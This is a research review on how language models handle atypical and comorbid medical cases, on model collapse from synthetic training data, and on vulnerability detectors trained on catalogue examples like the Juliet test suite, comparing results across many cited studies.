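The first attempts to measure the effect of atypical presentation used published cases. Shikino and colleagues gave ChatGPT their 25 graded vignettes in March 2024. Its first five suggestions included the correct disease for 67% of the least atypical cases, then 44%, 25% and 17% as the cases became more atypical.

ChatGPT succeeded less often in the more atypical cases, as expected, but each group had only four to nine cases. The paper's case-by-case list shows five successes among the six least atypical cases (83%), while its summary reports four. Based on the list, ChatGPT succeeded in nine of the 15 less atypical cases and two of the ten more atypical ones. If atypicality made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, according to an exact test.

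Results from a much larger collection seem to show the opposite. *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,562 reports of rare diseases, unusual presentations and unexpected responses to treatment. GPT-4o chose the correct diagnosis from four options in 87.9% of cases, and in about 77% when given only the first fifth of each report.

The multiple-choice format probably explains much of this success. The researchers selected the incorrect options automatically, by searching for diagnosis codes with similar wording. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes skin cancers, two of the three incorrect options were conditions of the right eye. A model could rule out options like these without understanding what was unusual about the patient. Perets and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which GPT-4 had to diagnose complex cases without being given options. Its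 first answer was correct in 39% of 70 cases in one study and 42% of 75 in the other.

CUPCase also has an open-ended version, which scores answers by how close they are in meaning to the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o averaged 76%, but the wrong options in the multiple-choice version averaged between 68% and 70% on the same scale, so a high score doesn't mean that the diagnosis was right. Perets and colleagues did not include typical cases for comparison, so neither version can show how much the unusual features reduce accuracy.

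Journals favour surprising cases, and the authors already know the diagnosis when they write, as *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) points out. The same applies to the reports used to test RaDaR.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much such hindsight might help in summaries of hospital records. Four models diagnosed 1,053 patients, once from a benchmark's summary and once from a reconstruction of what the hospital had recorded when the patient arrived. They were right 14.2 percentage points more often with the summary. Hindsight may explain only part of this difference, because the reconstruction also lacked the patient's account of the illness on arrival.

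CUPCase's reports date from 2012 to 2020, and Perets and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had been trained on them. A model that has memorized a published case may diagnose it correctly but fail on the next patient with the same unusual symptoms.

Chouayfati and colleagues' dataset, MTDiag, makes a better comparison possible. It puts the synthetic DDXPlus patients, 68,346 real emergency patients and 415 cases from published reports into one format, so a model can interview all three kinds of patient in the same way. If a model did well on the synthetic patients and badly on the others, that would be a useful warning. The paper introduces the dataset but reports no model scores, leaving that testing to later work.

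MTDiag's real patients are also less varied than those in an emergency department. It includes patients admitted to hospital only if the emergency doctors had already suspected at least one of their final diagnoses. The researchers chose this rule to give the models a fair chance, but it removes patients whose illness looked like something else on arrival. One of the proposed scores rewards a model for asking about symptoms that the HPO lists for the disease, especially the frequent ones, so a model that recognised an atypical patient from an unlisted clue could lose credit.

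### Patients with several conditions

The most recent evidence on comorbid patients comes from Kesmen and colleagues, who tested six models, including GPT-5.6, on generated cases. They used 200 patients for each number of conditions, from one to four. In one version of the test, the model received the full record. In the other, it interviewed a simulated patient and could ask up to 20 questions.

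| Conditions per patient | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, interview | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of patients for whom the model named exactly the right conditions, for cases built from DDXPlus.*

This measure is strict because a model fails if it adds one wrong condition, which is how GPT-5.6 could do so badly even on patients with a single disease. Scores would also fall with more conditions even if a model handled each one equally well. If Gemini 3.8 Flash had an independent 76% chance of getting each condition right, it would get both right in 58% of patients with two. It did so in only 23%, so the combination itself seems to cause additional errors.

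The records did contain enough information to identify most of the sets of conditions. A logistic regression recovered between 79% and 99% of them from the same kind of record, though it was fitted to these generated cases, which gives it an advantage over a model that was not.

To see how GPT-5.6 misses second diagnoses, Kesmen and colleagues then gave it patients with two equally severe conditions and opened each consultation with findings from one of them. GPT-5.6 found that condition about twice as often as the other. When the opening instead included symptoms that both conditions cause, it found the second condition in 51% of patients, up from 37%, but named both in only 32%, up from 27%. Making it ask all 20 questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. For patients with four conditions, it found an average of 1.9 by the end of the consultation.

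Each condition in these patients has the findings that its source lists, so the models are failing on combinations of fairly ordinary diseases. Real patients may be harder because one disease can hide another, but their records may also list earlier diagnoses and current medicines, which would make the second disease easier to find.

An older test that drew partly on real outpatient records found the same weakness. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined how ten models handled 45 cases with comorbidities or complications. GPT-4o missed or misjudged some of these conditions in 26 cases, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in eight. This suggests that reasoning can help more with written cases than with images, where the model may never have picked up the relevant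 detail. But HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model that also reasons, missed or misjudged conditions in 31 cases, the most of any model.

### Doctors and students on the same cases

The medical students' results in the anatomy test are the clearest evidence that difficulty does not explain most of the models' loss of accuracy on atypical images. The students had little experience of radiology, yet their accuracy fell by only 8 points on these images, while the average model's fell by 43.

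Nobody has made the same comparison for full diagnosis. Li and colleagues gave their cases to general practitioners as well as models. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, performed about as well as doctors with less than five years of experience, and the other nine did worse. On multiple-choice questions, the models generally beat the doctors. But the study did not sort cases by how typical they were, so we can't tell whether the doctors' lead was larger for atypical patients.

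For CUPCase, two rheumatologists each reviewed one of GPT-4o's mistakes. In the first case, the model diagnosed a parasitic infection in a woman with lupus whose urine had repeatedly contained the parasite, and the rheumatologist thought the infection could explain many of her symptoms. The other rheumatologist considered the second case difficult even for an experienced doctor. These comments make the mistakes understandable, but two cases can't show how often doctors would make similar ones.

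The vignettes that Shikino and colleagues used include the initial misdiagnosis, so doctors had struggled with those patients too. No doctors were tested on the same 25 cases, and their results might have made ChatGPT's fall in accuracy from 67% to 17% look less alarming.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Models from the second half of 2026 still do badly on some unusual patients. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics and nearly all with X-rays or other images. The systems gave acceptable answers in 47 of 224 attempts (21%), and the best system passed only eight cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture.

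The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. Each case had to contain something experts expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a history that conflicts with the image. Some of the wrong multiple-choice options were answers the systems had given to open questions. Sharma and colleagues consider the material suitable for a surgical trainee, but they tested no trainees and included no matched set of typical patients. Their 21% therefore can't be compared with GPT-5's 44% on atypical anatomy.

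The systems tended to make the same mistakes. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong answer, so a patient who asks a second system for another opinion may get the same wrong answer. Results also depended on the question format. Six cases appeared both as multiple-choice and as open questions, and in 16 of 42 comparisons a system passed one version and failed the other.

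*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, with information arriving over three rounds. Newer models generally did better, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. Across all models, only about a third of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round were correct by the last. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight, while the weaker Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Better models may therefore be less likely to stick with an initial diagnosis, although these numbers are small. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' mistakes to those of inexperienced doctors, but no doctors worked through the cases.

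More medical knowledge alone is unlikely to close the gap. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models, which scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines but only 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised patient scenarios and 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world scenarios based on laboratory results. In the real-world scenarios, the models were fairly good at identifying the relevant information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to the right evidence (0.165). The tasks differed across the three parts of the benchmark, so the fall in scores does not measure the effect of atypical patients.

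It is still unknown whether the gap between typical and atypical patients has narrowed. The late-2026 tests show that unusual and comorbid cases remain difficult, but none repeats a matched comparison on newer models. AdversarialAnatomyBench's images and code are public, so researchers could rerun it on current models. Some of those models may have been trained on the images, in which case a higher score would be hard to interpret without testing on new images.

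## Does the loss grow with textbook-style pretraining or repeated generation?

Generated text can enter a model's training in two ways. A developer may have one model write textbook-style material and add it to the data used to pretrain another. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Generated text may also build up on the web and in medical records, and later models may then learn from it and produce more. Most research on "model collapse", a loose term for the loss of quality or variety when models learn from earlier models' output, concerns this cycle.

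### One round of generated textbooks

The largest controlled comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by researchers at Meta. The team trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens to compare ordinary web text with reworded web text and generated textbooks. A model produced the reworded text by rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It produced each textbook by turning a web page into a ten-chapter outline, then writing each chapter from the outline alone. One outline covered the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training.

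Reworded pages resemble record-derived data because an odd detail in the original can survive the rewording. The textbooks are closer to reference-derived data because the model writes each chapter from an outline, and anything missing from the outline is already lost.

Kang and colleagues measured loss on unseen text from 15 sources, including medical papers, court opinions and books. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

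| Training text | Loss compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Higher |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Lower after about 20 billion tokens |
| Reworded text only | About the same |
| One third or two thirds reworded text, the rest web text | Lower |

*Results for models with 1 billion parameters.*

With large amounts of data, a mix containing one-third reworded text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training as web text alone to reach the same loss. When Kang and colleagues tried ten proportions, the best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models and small amounts of data, though it rose as models and datasets grew. The best share of text reworded in the style of Wikipedia was consistently about 30%.

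A narrower vocabulary doesn't explain these results. Web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to the test material's, but adding generated text improved predictions. Part of the benefit may have come from the generated text being cleaner, since the web text was unfiltered.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released in 2023 wrote the textbooks, so a current model might write better ones. Size alone may not help much. For reworded text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better training data than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one. Kang and colleagues did not repeat this test with textbooks. How a textbook is organised also seems to matter. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports better results from organising the material at the level of the whole book.

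Like overall diagnostic accuracy, loss on general text is an average, so it can improve while a model gets worse on unusual patients. The study shows that too much textbook-style text harms general prediction, but it does not show whether a smaller amount harms the diagnosis of unusual patients.

### When adding mismatched data raises the error

A mathematical account of training on mixed data comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so their analysis covers cases written from a textbook as well as the output of earlier models. For a simple linear model with far more examples than features, the error on real data is approximately

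error ≈ σ² · d/n + p² · c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels, d the number of features, n the total number of training examples, p the synthetic share, and c² the mismatch between synthetic and real data. More examples shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. If the synthetic share stays the same, the error eventually stops falling, however much data the developer adds. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse.

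The formula also shows when synthetic data helps. Take 100 features, a noise level of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, which the paper classes as high-quality synthetic data. With 1,000 real examples, the error is 0.1. Adding 1,000 synthetic examples lowers it to 0.075, because the benefit of a larger sample outweighs the mismatch. With 100,000 real examples, the error is 0.001, and adding 100,000 synthetic examples raises it to about 0.026. The results for RaDaR, the rare-disease model, fit this pattern, since the gains were largest for diseases that had no real training cases.

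This theory assumes that synthetic examples have the same mix of features as real ones but differ in how those features relate to the labels. Its formula therefore does not describe what happens when unusual combinations of features are missing. The formula applies better to the simulated depression questionnaires. There, the trained model ranked people less well because the rate of suicidal thoughts was wrong, not because the other symptoms were too uniform.

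Experiments partly support the theory. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, the error levelled off as predicted. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories, synthetic stories slowed its improvement, but they only expect a plateau to follow.

Kang and colleagues present their results as evidence against the prediction that any synthetic data must eventually do harm. Their fitted curves imply that, with unlimited data and model size, every mixture they tested would beat web text alone, but this extrapolates far beyond their models, which had at most 3 billion parameters. The two findings are also compatible, because Dohmatob and colleagues compare synthetic data with real data drawn from the same distribution as the test. Unfiltered web pages, like generated text, differ from books and medical papers, so replacing some of those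 pages with generated text can improve results.

### How a 1% category disappears by chance

Repeated generation can remove rare cases even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition, and a developer trains a generator on 100 real cases. On average, one of those cases will have the condition, but there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none will. If none do, the generator never produces the condition, and neither does any later model trained only on generated cases.

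If the sample includes one such case, the generator gives the condition to 1% of its patients, and the next sample of 100 has the same chance of missing it. After five rounds, the chance that the condition has disappeared is about 73%. That chance keeps growing because a condition can recover from a low count but not from zero.

Larger samples slow this loss considerably. With 1,000 cases per round, the chance of losing the condition is about 4% after five rounds and 18% after ten. With 10,000 cases, it is negligible even after ten. The risk depends on the number of cases with the condition, not the size of the whole dataset, so a disease with a single case in a dataset of a million records is about as likely to be lost as one with a single case in a dataset of a hundred.

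*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process for a simplified language model. If each model is trained only on the previous model's output, eventually only one category remains, and each category's chance of being that one equals its original share. A condition that starts at 1% therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. The number of rounds needed to reach a single category grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round, but rare categories usually disappear much earlier.

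Keeping the original real data in every training set prevents this total collapse. In the example, each round would include a real case of the condition, so the condition could return after the generator had stopped producing it. Keeping the whole distribution close to the original is harder. Seddik and colleagues prove a guarantee for this that requires far more real data than synthetic, though a developer might manage with less.

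This example assumes that generators have no bias toward common cases. If they have one, the expected share of a rare condition falls in every round, and the condition disappears sooner.

### Medical records that models learn from each other

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive medical experiment, reported in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained one model on real data, trained a second on the first model's output, and continued until four models had learned from generated data. Each new model started from the same pretrained base and was trained only on its predecessor's output. This design separates the effect of the data from the effect of training one model for longer, but it uses no real training data after the first round.

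The paper's abstract lists effusions (fluid around the lungs) among the findings that vanished, but in the detailed results, the losses differed between types of data.

| Type of generated data | Findings that vanished or declined | Findings that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Written chest X-ray reports | Mass, nodule and fracture, all absent by the last round | Pneumonia, effusion, enlarged heart |
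| Reports written from real X-rays | Consolidation, fluid in the lungs, enlarged heart | Effusion and collapsed lung: conflicting figures |
| Chest X-ray images | Consolidation, pneumonia, lung opacity | Effusion, enlarged heart, partly collapsed lung tissue |

In the written reports, common findings survived and rarer ones disappeared, as in the sampling example, but chance was probably not the main cause. The first model was trained on 216,307 reports, far too many for fractures to vanish by chance in four rounds. The GPT-2 model that wrote the reports sampled each token from only the 50 most probable, at a setting that further favoured the most likely ones, so each round removed some improbable wording by design. Vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200.

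A separate test used 790 notes from several medical specialties. The number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 464 in the first generated set and 222 in the fourth. Nearly half of this loss occurred in the first round, which is the round most relevant to data that developers generate only once. Some of that first drop may reflect less text, because the paper's figures imply that the first generated set had about 40% fewer words than the real notes.

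Every model that wrote X-ray reports was trained on the same 9,781 real images, but the later models learned from generated reports. By the last round, only 0.9% of the reports were distinct, compared with 96.2% at the start. The share of reports that described nothing acutely wrong when the patient had a serious condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The real images did not prevent this loss of variety because each model was still trained to reproduce its predecessor's reports.

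Some of the figures from this experiment conflict, so the exact values deserve caution. He and colleagues report that detection of effusion fell from 83% to almost zero, but also that effusion rates stayed stable. They report that detection of collapsed lung fell from 82% to 30%, but elsewhere that the models found it in 95.2% of all images, up from 34.2%. They also report that 95.2% of images received a normal report. The loss of variety is clear, but the 40% figure is only a rough guide to its clinical effect.

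Two doctors also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% after one round of training on generated summaries, and about 88% in the last two rounds. The system was weak from the start, as the 57% shows. It was a version of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, and a better starting model might lose less in each round.

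He and colleagues also tested whether generated images could train a diagnostic model that works on real patients. A classifier trained on 5,000 generated X-rays did worse on most conditions than one trained on 5,000 real X-rays. Its AUC was 0.13 lower for lung lesions, and 0.08 lower for fractures and for effusion. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance. The AUC for effusion fell even though effusion remained common in the generated images, so a finding can keep its frequency but lose the details that a classifier needs to recognise it.

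Simple counts can hide such losses. When He and colleagues repeated the text experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 eye-clinic notes, vocabulary more than tripled, mostly through irrelevant words, while terms for the different types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) describes an experiment with pictures of clothing in which even typical examples were lost while the category's count stayed high. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added random noise between rounds, which pushed other items into the category and good examples of bags out of its centre.

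Models can also miss rare findings without repeated generation. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) examines models that write reports from CT scans and tend to repeat stock descriptions of a normal scan. These models detected 0% to 8.8% of the rarest quarter of findings, compared with 19% to 30% of the common ones. A system that identified the findings before writing the text detected rare and common findings about equally well. Some of what He and colleagues observed may therefore come from how report generators work, with repetition making it worse.

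### Mixing in real data and filtering

He and colleagues tested three remedies on a smaller set of 5,000 reports per round: adding fresh real reports, generating more synthetic ones, and filtering. They measured the final model's perplexity on real reports, which is lower when the model predicts them better, and how many different words it used in its own reports.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in the output |
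|---|---|---|
| Starting model, real reports only | about 5 | 6,025 |
| No real reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| No real reports, up to five times as many synthetic ones | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

*Results after four rounds. Elsewhere the paper gives 3,611 words for the starting model.*

A quarter of real data restored most of the model's ability to predict real reports but almost none of the variety in its output. This is possible because a model can learn that an unusual report might occur and still not write one when the generation process favours probable words. A developer who checked only the prediction score might miss this and use the model to generate a very uniform set of cases.

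Adding more synthetic data did not help because it repeated the same narrow material. For images, using 75% real data gave the most consistent protection, although results varied by measure. The male share of generated patients rose from 53% to about 70% without real images, but stayed at 53% when half the images were real. Patients' ages were as distorted with 25% real images as with none, and only about a quarter less distorted with 75% than with none.

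The filter compared each generated report with the real ones and kept the 75% that were closest. It also favoured the real reports that were furthest from the average, to preserve unusual cases. Filtering more than doubled the vocabulary, to 93 words, which is still a tiny fraction of the original. The results don't show how much of the gain came from each part of the filter.

A filter of this kind depends on a representative set of real cases. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the comparison set is incomplete, as it might be at one hospital. They proved, for normally distributed data, that a filter that repeatedly selects the cases nearest to a fixed ideal eventually removes all variety, even if the developer keeps all the original real data. Without such a filter, keeping all the data preserves most of the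 variety (about 98% of the variance with 100 samples per round).

A textbook description is an even narrower standard than one hospital's patients. A developer who generates cases, keeps those closest to the textbook and trains the next generator on them would be doing roughly what Qiao and colleagues warn against. Their proof assumes that selection always pulls towards a single point. Textbook chapters would provide one point per disease, so the generator would probably end up producing one standard patient for each disease.

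### What counts as model collapse?

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses a broad definition, in which generative models get worse as they train on more and more generated data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. Some concern whether average error rises at all, rises disastrously, or grows without limit. Others concern the shape of the data, such as whether all variety disappears, distinct groups merge, the tail is lost, or models generate cases that could not occur. The last concerns a change in how fast models improve with more data.

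The same results can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In an experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data after each round and train only on the newest output. In practice, generated text is added to existing real text. When data accumulates like this, average error provably stays within a limit in simple models. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, likewise proves for simple models that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or developers keep the old data. By this standard, the experiment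 by He and colleagues is a worst case, except for its tests with real data mixed in.

This argument does not refute *Strong Model Collapse*, because an error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone. Schaeffer and colleagues argue persuasively that web-scale models won't become useless, but Dohmatob and colleagues give good reason to think that mismatched data can do lasting harm.

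Neither side offers much reassurance about the tail. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in a simple sampling model with as much text as the internet holds, developers could train trillions of models before total collapse, when only one category remains. But a condition with ten recorded cases could disappear within a few dozen rounds. The guarantees for accumulating data also concern average error rather than the tail. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect some real tail data to be lost, though nobody knows how fast.

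### Does this apply to cases written from a reference?

Developers usually generate reference-derived data once and do not use the model trained on it to write the next set. The large declines over four or five rounds are therefore weak evidence about such data. Evidence from a single round is more relevant, including the early loss of medical terms and the harm from too many generated textbooks.

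The two processes also tend to lose different cases. Repeated generation removes rare categories first, because they have the fewest examples. A generator that works through a catalogue keeps the rare diseases but loses the patients who lack the usual signs. If the developer generates each new dataset from the same catalogue, this loss won't shrink, but it won't necessarily grow.

The loss could grow if generated cases became the source for later ones. A hospital might train a model on textbook cases, use it to draft records, and then train the next model on those records. According to a figure cited by He and colleagues, 31.5% of US hospitals had already put generative AI into clinical workflows in 2024. But doctors can correct the drafts, and new observations of real patients continue to enter the records. In the analysis by Seddik and colleagues, a less varied starting point also leads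 to faster total collapse, so a chain that began with textbook patients would start with less variety and lose it sooner.

Keeping real data is the best-supported protection in both theory and experiment, but a developer without real records can't use it. Going back to the textbook in every round would restore the symptoms it lists, but not the ones it leaves out.

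## What happens when security models learn from catalogue examples?

Software security allows a more direct test than medicine. The Juliet test suite consists of small artificial programs that illustrate flaws listed in the CWE catalogue. Researchers have used these programs to train models that detect flaws in code, and the models did far worse on real software. But models trained on real code often did badly too, so the catalogue examples can't be the only cause.

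### From a catalogue entry to a test program

Entry CWE-761 covers programs that release a block of memory from the wrong place. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a catalogue-style example of about ten lines. A loop moves a pointer (a variable that holds a location in memory) along a piece of text until it reaches a certain character. The program then releases the memory from where the pointer stopped instead of from the start of the block, and a comment marks the mistake. The correct version only needs to store the location where the block began.

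They contrast this with a real flaw in pppd, a Linux program that manages network connections. The program copies a name sent by another computer into a fixed amount of space. It checks the length first, as a textbook would recommend, so the flawed function looks a lot like a careful one. But the check compares the wrong quantities and never rejects a name that is too long. The repair was simple, but to notice the flaw, a reader has to know what two length variables mean, where the rest of the program got them, and what an earlier check has already ruled out.

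A flaw's cause can also be many lines away from its effect. *VELVET* (Ding, Suneja and colleagues, 2021) describes a flaw in the video software FFmpeg in which a variable gets the wrong starting value on line 16 of a function and the program goes wrong on line 146.

*When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery* (Arasteh and Hauser, 2025) lists Juliet's samples for 16 types of flaw, and about 68% of those samples involve more than one function. But the functions are small and do little besides demonstrate the flaw. Real functions contain plenty of unrelated code, and sometimes a safety check that doesn't work.

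### How far detectors fall on real projects

Chakraborty and colleagues tested a detector that other researchers had trained on Juliet. It had an F1 score of 84% on Juliet itself. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed functions that the detector flags), and is high only when both are high.

The new tests used two collections of real functions. One came from the Chromium browser and Debian Linux, and the other from FFmpeg and QEMU, a program that emulates computers. The researchers also retrained the same detector on two kinds of real code.

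| Training data | Chromium and Debian | FFmpeg and QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet (about 12,000 functions) | 11% | 38% |
| Open-source code labelled by analysis tools (about 1.3 million functions) | 24% | 47% |
| Other functions from the projects in the test | 15% | 46% |

*F1 score of one detector after three kinds of training.*

The first row looks like strong evidence against catalogue examples. The detector found only 6.5% of the flawed functions in Chromium and Debian. In FFmpeg and QEMU, 33% of the functions it flagged were flawed, which is worse than flagging at random, since 45% of the functions in that collection are flawed.

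In the last row, training on functions from the same projects as the test set raised F1 by only 4 and 8 points, so most of the fall from 84% would have happened even with realistic training data. Real code is harder to judge, and the Juliet score was probably inflated. After the detector's preprocessing, 69% of the Juliet samples were duplicates, so the detector had probably seen copies of many test programs during training.

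Training on open-source code labelled by analysis tools gave the best results, but that collection was about a hundred times as large as Juliet, so the gain may have come from its size. The exact scores also call for some caution because they are inconsistent. The paper reports that 38% of the Juliet-trained detector's answers on Chromium and Debian were correct, but if 9% of those functions were flawed, as the paper says, the detector's precision and recall imply that about 90% were correct.

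Ding and colleagues set a more precise task, finding the faulty line in a function already known to be flawed. After training on Juliet, their model chose the right line in 99.6% of Juliet functions but only 12% of real ones. After further training on about 2,500 real flawed functions, its accuracy on real code rose to 43.6%.

A fairly small number of real cases therefore made a large difference. But the study doesn't show whether the Juliet stage helped, because it includes no model trained on the real functions alone. The two collections also had different mixes of flaws. Integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, made up 56% of the real flaws and 22% of Juliet's.

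The extra training helped much less when the model had to decide whether a function was flawed at all. Its accuracy on real functions rose only from 56% to 59%, where random guessing would get 50%.

### Showing the detector less of the program

How a detector analyses a program can matter as much as its training data. Arasteh and Hauser trained two detectors on Juliet and tested them on 24 real flawed programs from Debian packages. Bin2vec, which analyses whole functions, found two of the flaws. BinHunter, which uses a technique called slicing to extract only the part of a function relevant to a possible flaw, found 17.

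Most of the code in a Juliet function relates to its flaw, which is not true of a real function. Slicing probably works because it makes a real function more like a Juliet example. A detector that reads whole functions may learn what Juliet functions generally look like, which is little help with a long function from a real program.

The researchers wanted to see whether anything learned from Juliet would carry over to real code, so they began testing at the exact locations of known flaws. BinHunter would probably find a smaller share of flaws in an open search. The sample of 24 programs is also small.

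Reducing the input does not always help. RareSeek-R1, the rare-disease model, did much worse when it received only the findings that its reference listed. A slice, by contrast, follows the connections in the program itself, so it can keep a relevant statement that no catalogue mentions.

A better design also helped with real training data. Chakraborty and colleagues built a detector that represents a program as a graph of its parts and their connections, and that compensates for the small share of flawed examples in its training data. Its F1 score was 41% on Chromium and Debian and 64% on FFmpeg and QEMU, compared with 15% and 46% for the older detector trained on the same projects.

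### Real training data can fail too

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces an independent test called BenchVul. It covers the 25 types of flaw that MITRE, which maintains the CWE, ranks as most dangerous. Each type has 50 flawed functions and 50 corrected ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

UniXcoder, a small language model for code, was trained on BigVul, a widely used collection of real flaws. It correctly classified 77.6% of the BigVul functions held back from training, but only 51.9% of BenchVul functions. On BenchVul, it barely distinguished flawed functions from sound ones, flagging 91% of the flawed functions and about 87% of the sound ones.

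Poor labels are one likely reason. Collections like BigVul usually treat a function as flawed if programmers changed it in a security update, but such updates often include unrelated changes. Li and colleagues cite earlier checks that found only 25% of BigVul's labelled fixes valid, compared with 91% in the CleanVul collection. UniXcoder scored 69.5% on BenchVul after training on CleanVul. Catalogue examples are easier to label accurately because their writers put the flaw in deliberately and know where it is.

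Real collections can also give a false impression of how common flaws are. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, tested detectors on whole programs, the way a company would use them. (The first author is a different Chakraborty.) The test contained 1,110 functions with known flaws and 913,249 without.

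LineVul, a detector trained on BigVul, still caught 90% of the flaws, but it raised 114,629 false alarms, more than 100 for every flaw it found. Its precision fell from 96% on BigVul to 1%. Some of the false alarms may have been unreported flaws, but probably not enough to change the result much.

Flaws are also overrepresented in catalogue data, where 45% of the Juliet functions in the 2020 experiment were flawed. But when the researchers retrained LineVul on data in which flaws were as rare as in whole programs, it found almost none of them. A detector that called every function sound would be right more than 99% of the time, so learning to find flaws could improve its accuracy only slightly.

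### Generated examples in a realistic setting

Generated examples can be more varied than Juliet's. To fill gaps in the real data, Li and colleagues built a generator that starts from a CWE number and its description, so its output is reference-derived. A language model works in four steps:

1. It invents an application and a way in which someone might attack it, choosing the programming language, the users and the purpose. It keeps a record of earlier settings to avoid repeating them.
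2. It writes a function with a subtle flaw that fits the setting, without comments that give the flaw away.
3. It looks for the flaw and writes a corrected version.
4. It compares the two versions and checks that the flaw is present in one and gone from the other.

A second language model then checks each pair. Choosing the setting before writing the code gives the generator a different starting point each time, much as the case profiles used for simulated patients do.

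The researchers added 100 generated flaws of each type, 2,500 in all, to 38,863 real ones. UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. The gain was especially large for passwords written directly into a program's code, where accuracy rose from 60% to 83%. The combined real collections had only 21 examples of this flaw.

But the same generator had also supplied test functions wherever BenchVul was short of real ones. There were only 21 real examples of the password flaw, so at least 29 of its 50 flawed test functions must have been generated. The detector could therefore have learned the generator's style. If 58% of the test functions for this flaw were generated, accuracy on them could have risen from 60% to 100% while accuracy on the real ones stayed at 60%. That would produce the reported overall score of 83%.

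The result for the whole test is more encouraging. If the detector's accuracy started at 76.7% on both real and generated functions, the generated ones would have to make up at least 46% of the test to explain the entire gain. A smaller share would be enough if its accuracy on generated functions started lower. The paper doesn't give the share, but some types had thousands of real candidates and accuracy improved for nearly all 25 types, so the detector probably improved on real functions too.

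Li and colleagues report no separate score for the real test functions, so how much the model improved on them is unknown. BenchVul may also be easier than ordinary code. Before they added any generated examples, UniXcoder scored 76.7% on BenchVul but only 58.4% on real functions held back from its own training collection.

*VulnScout-C* (Lassoued, Mbarek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for a detector trained on several datasets in turn. The paper tests the detector on CASTLE, a set of 250 short programs written by hand, 150 of which are flawed.

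| Training data | Correct answers on CASTLE |
|---|---|
| Juliet only | 18.0% |
| Juliet and three other collections | 28.0% |
| The same, plus 33,565 newly generated programs | 79.6% |

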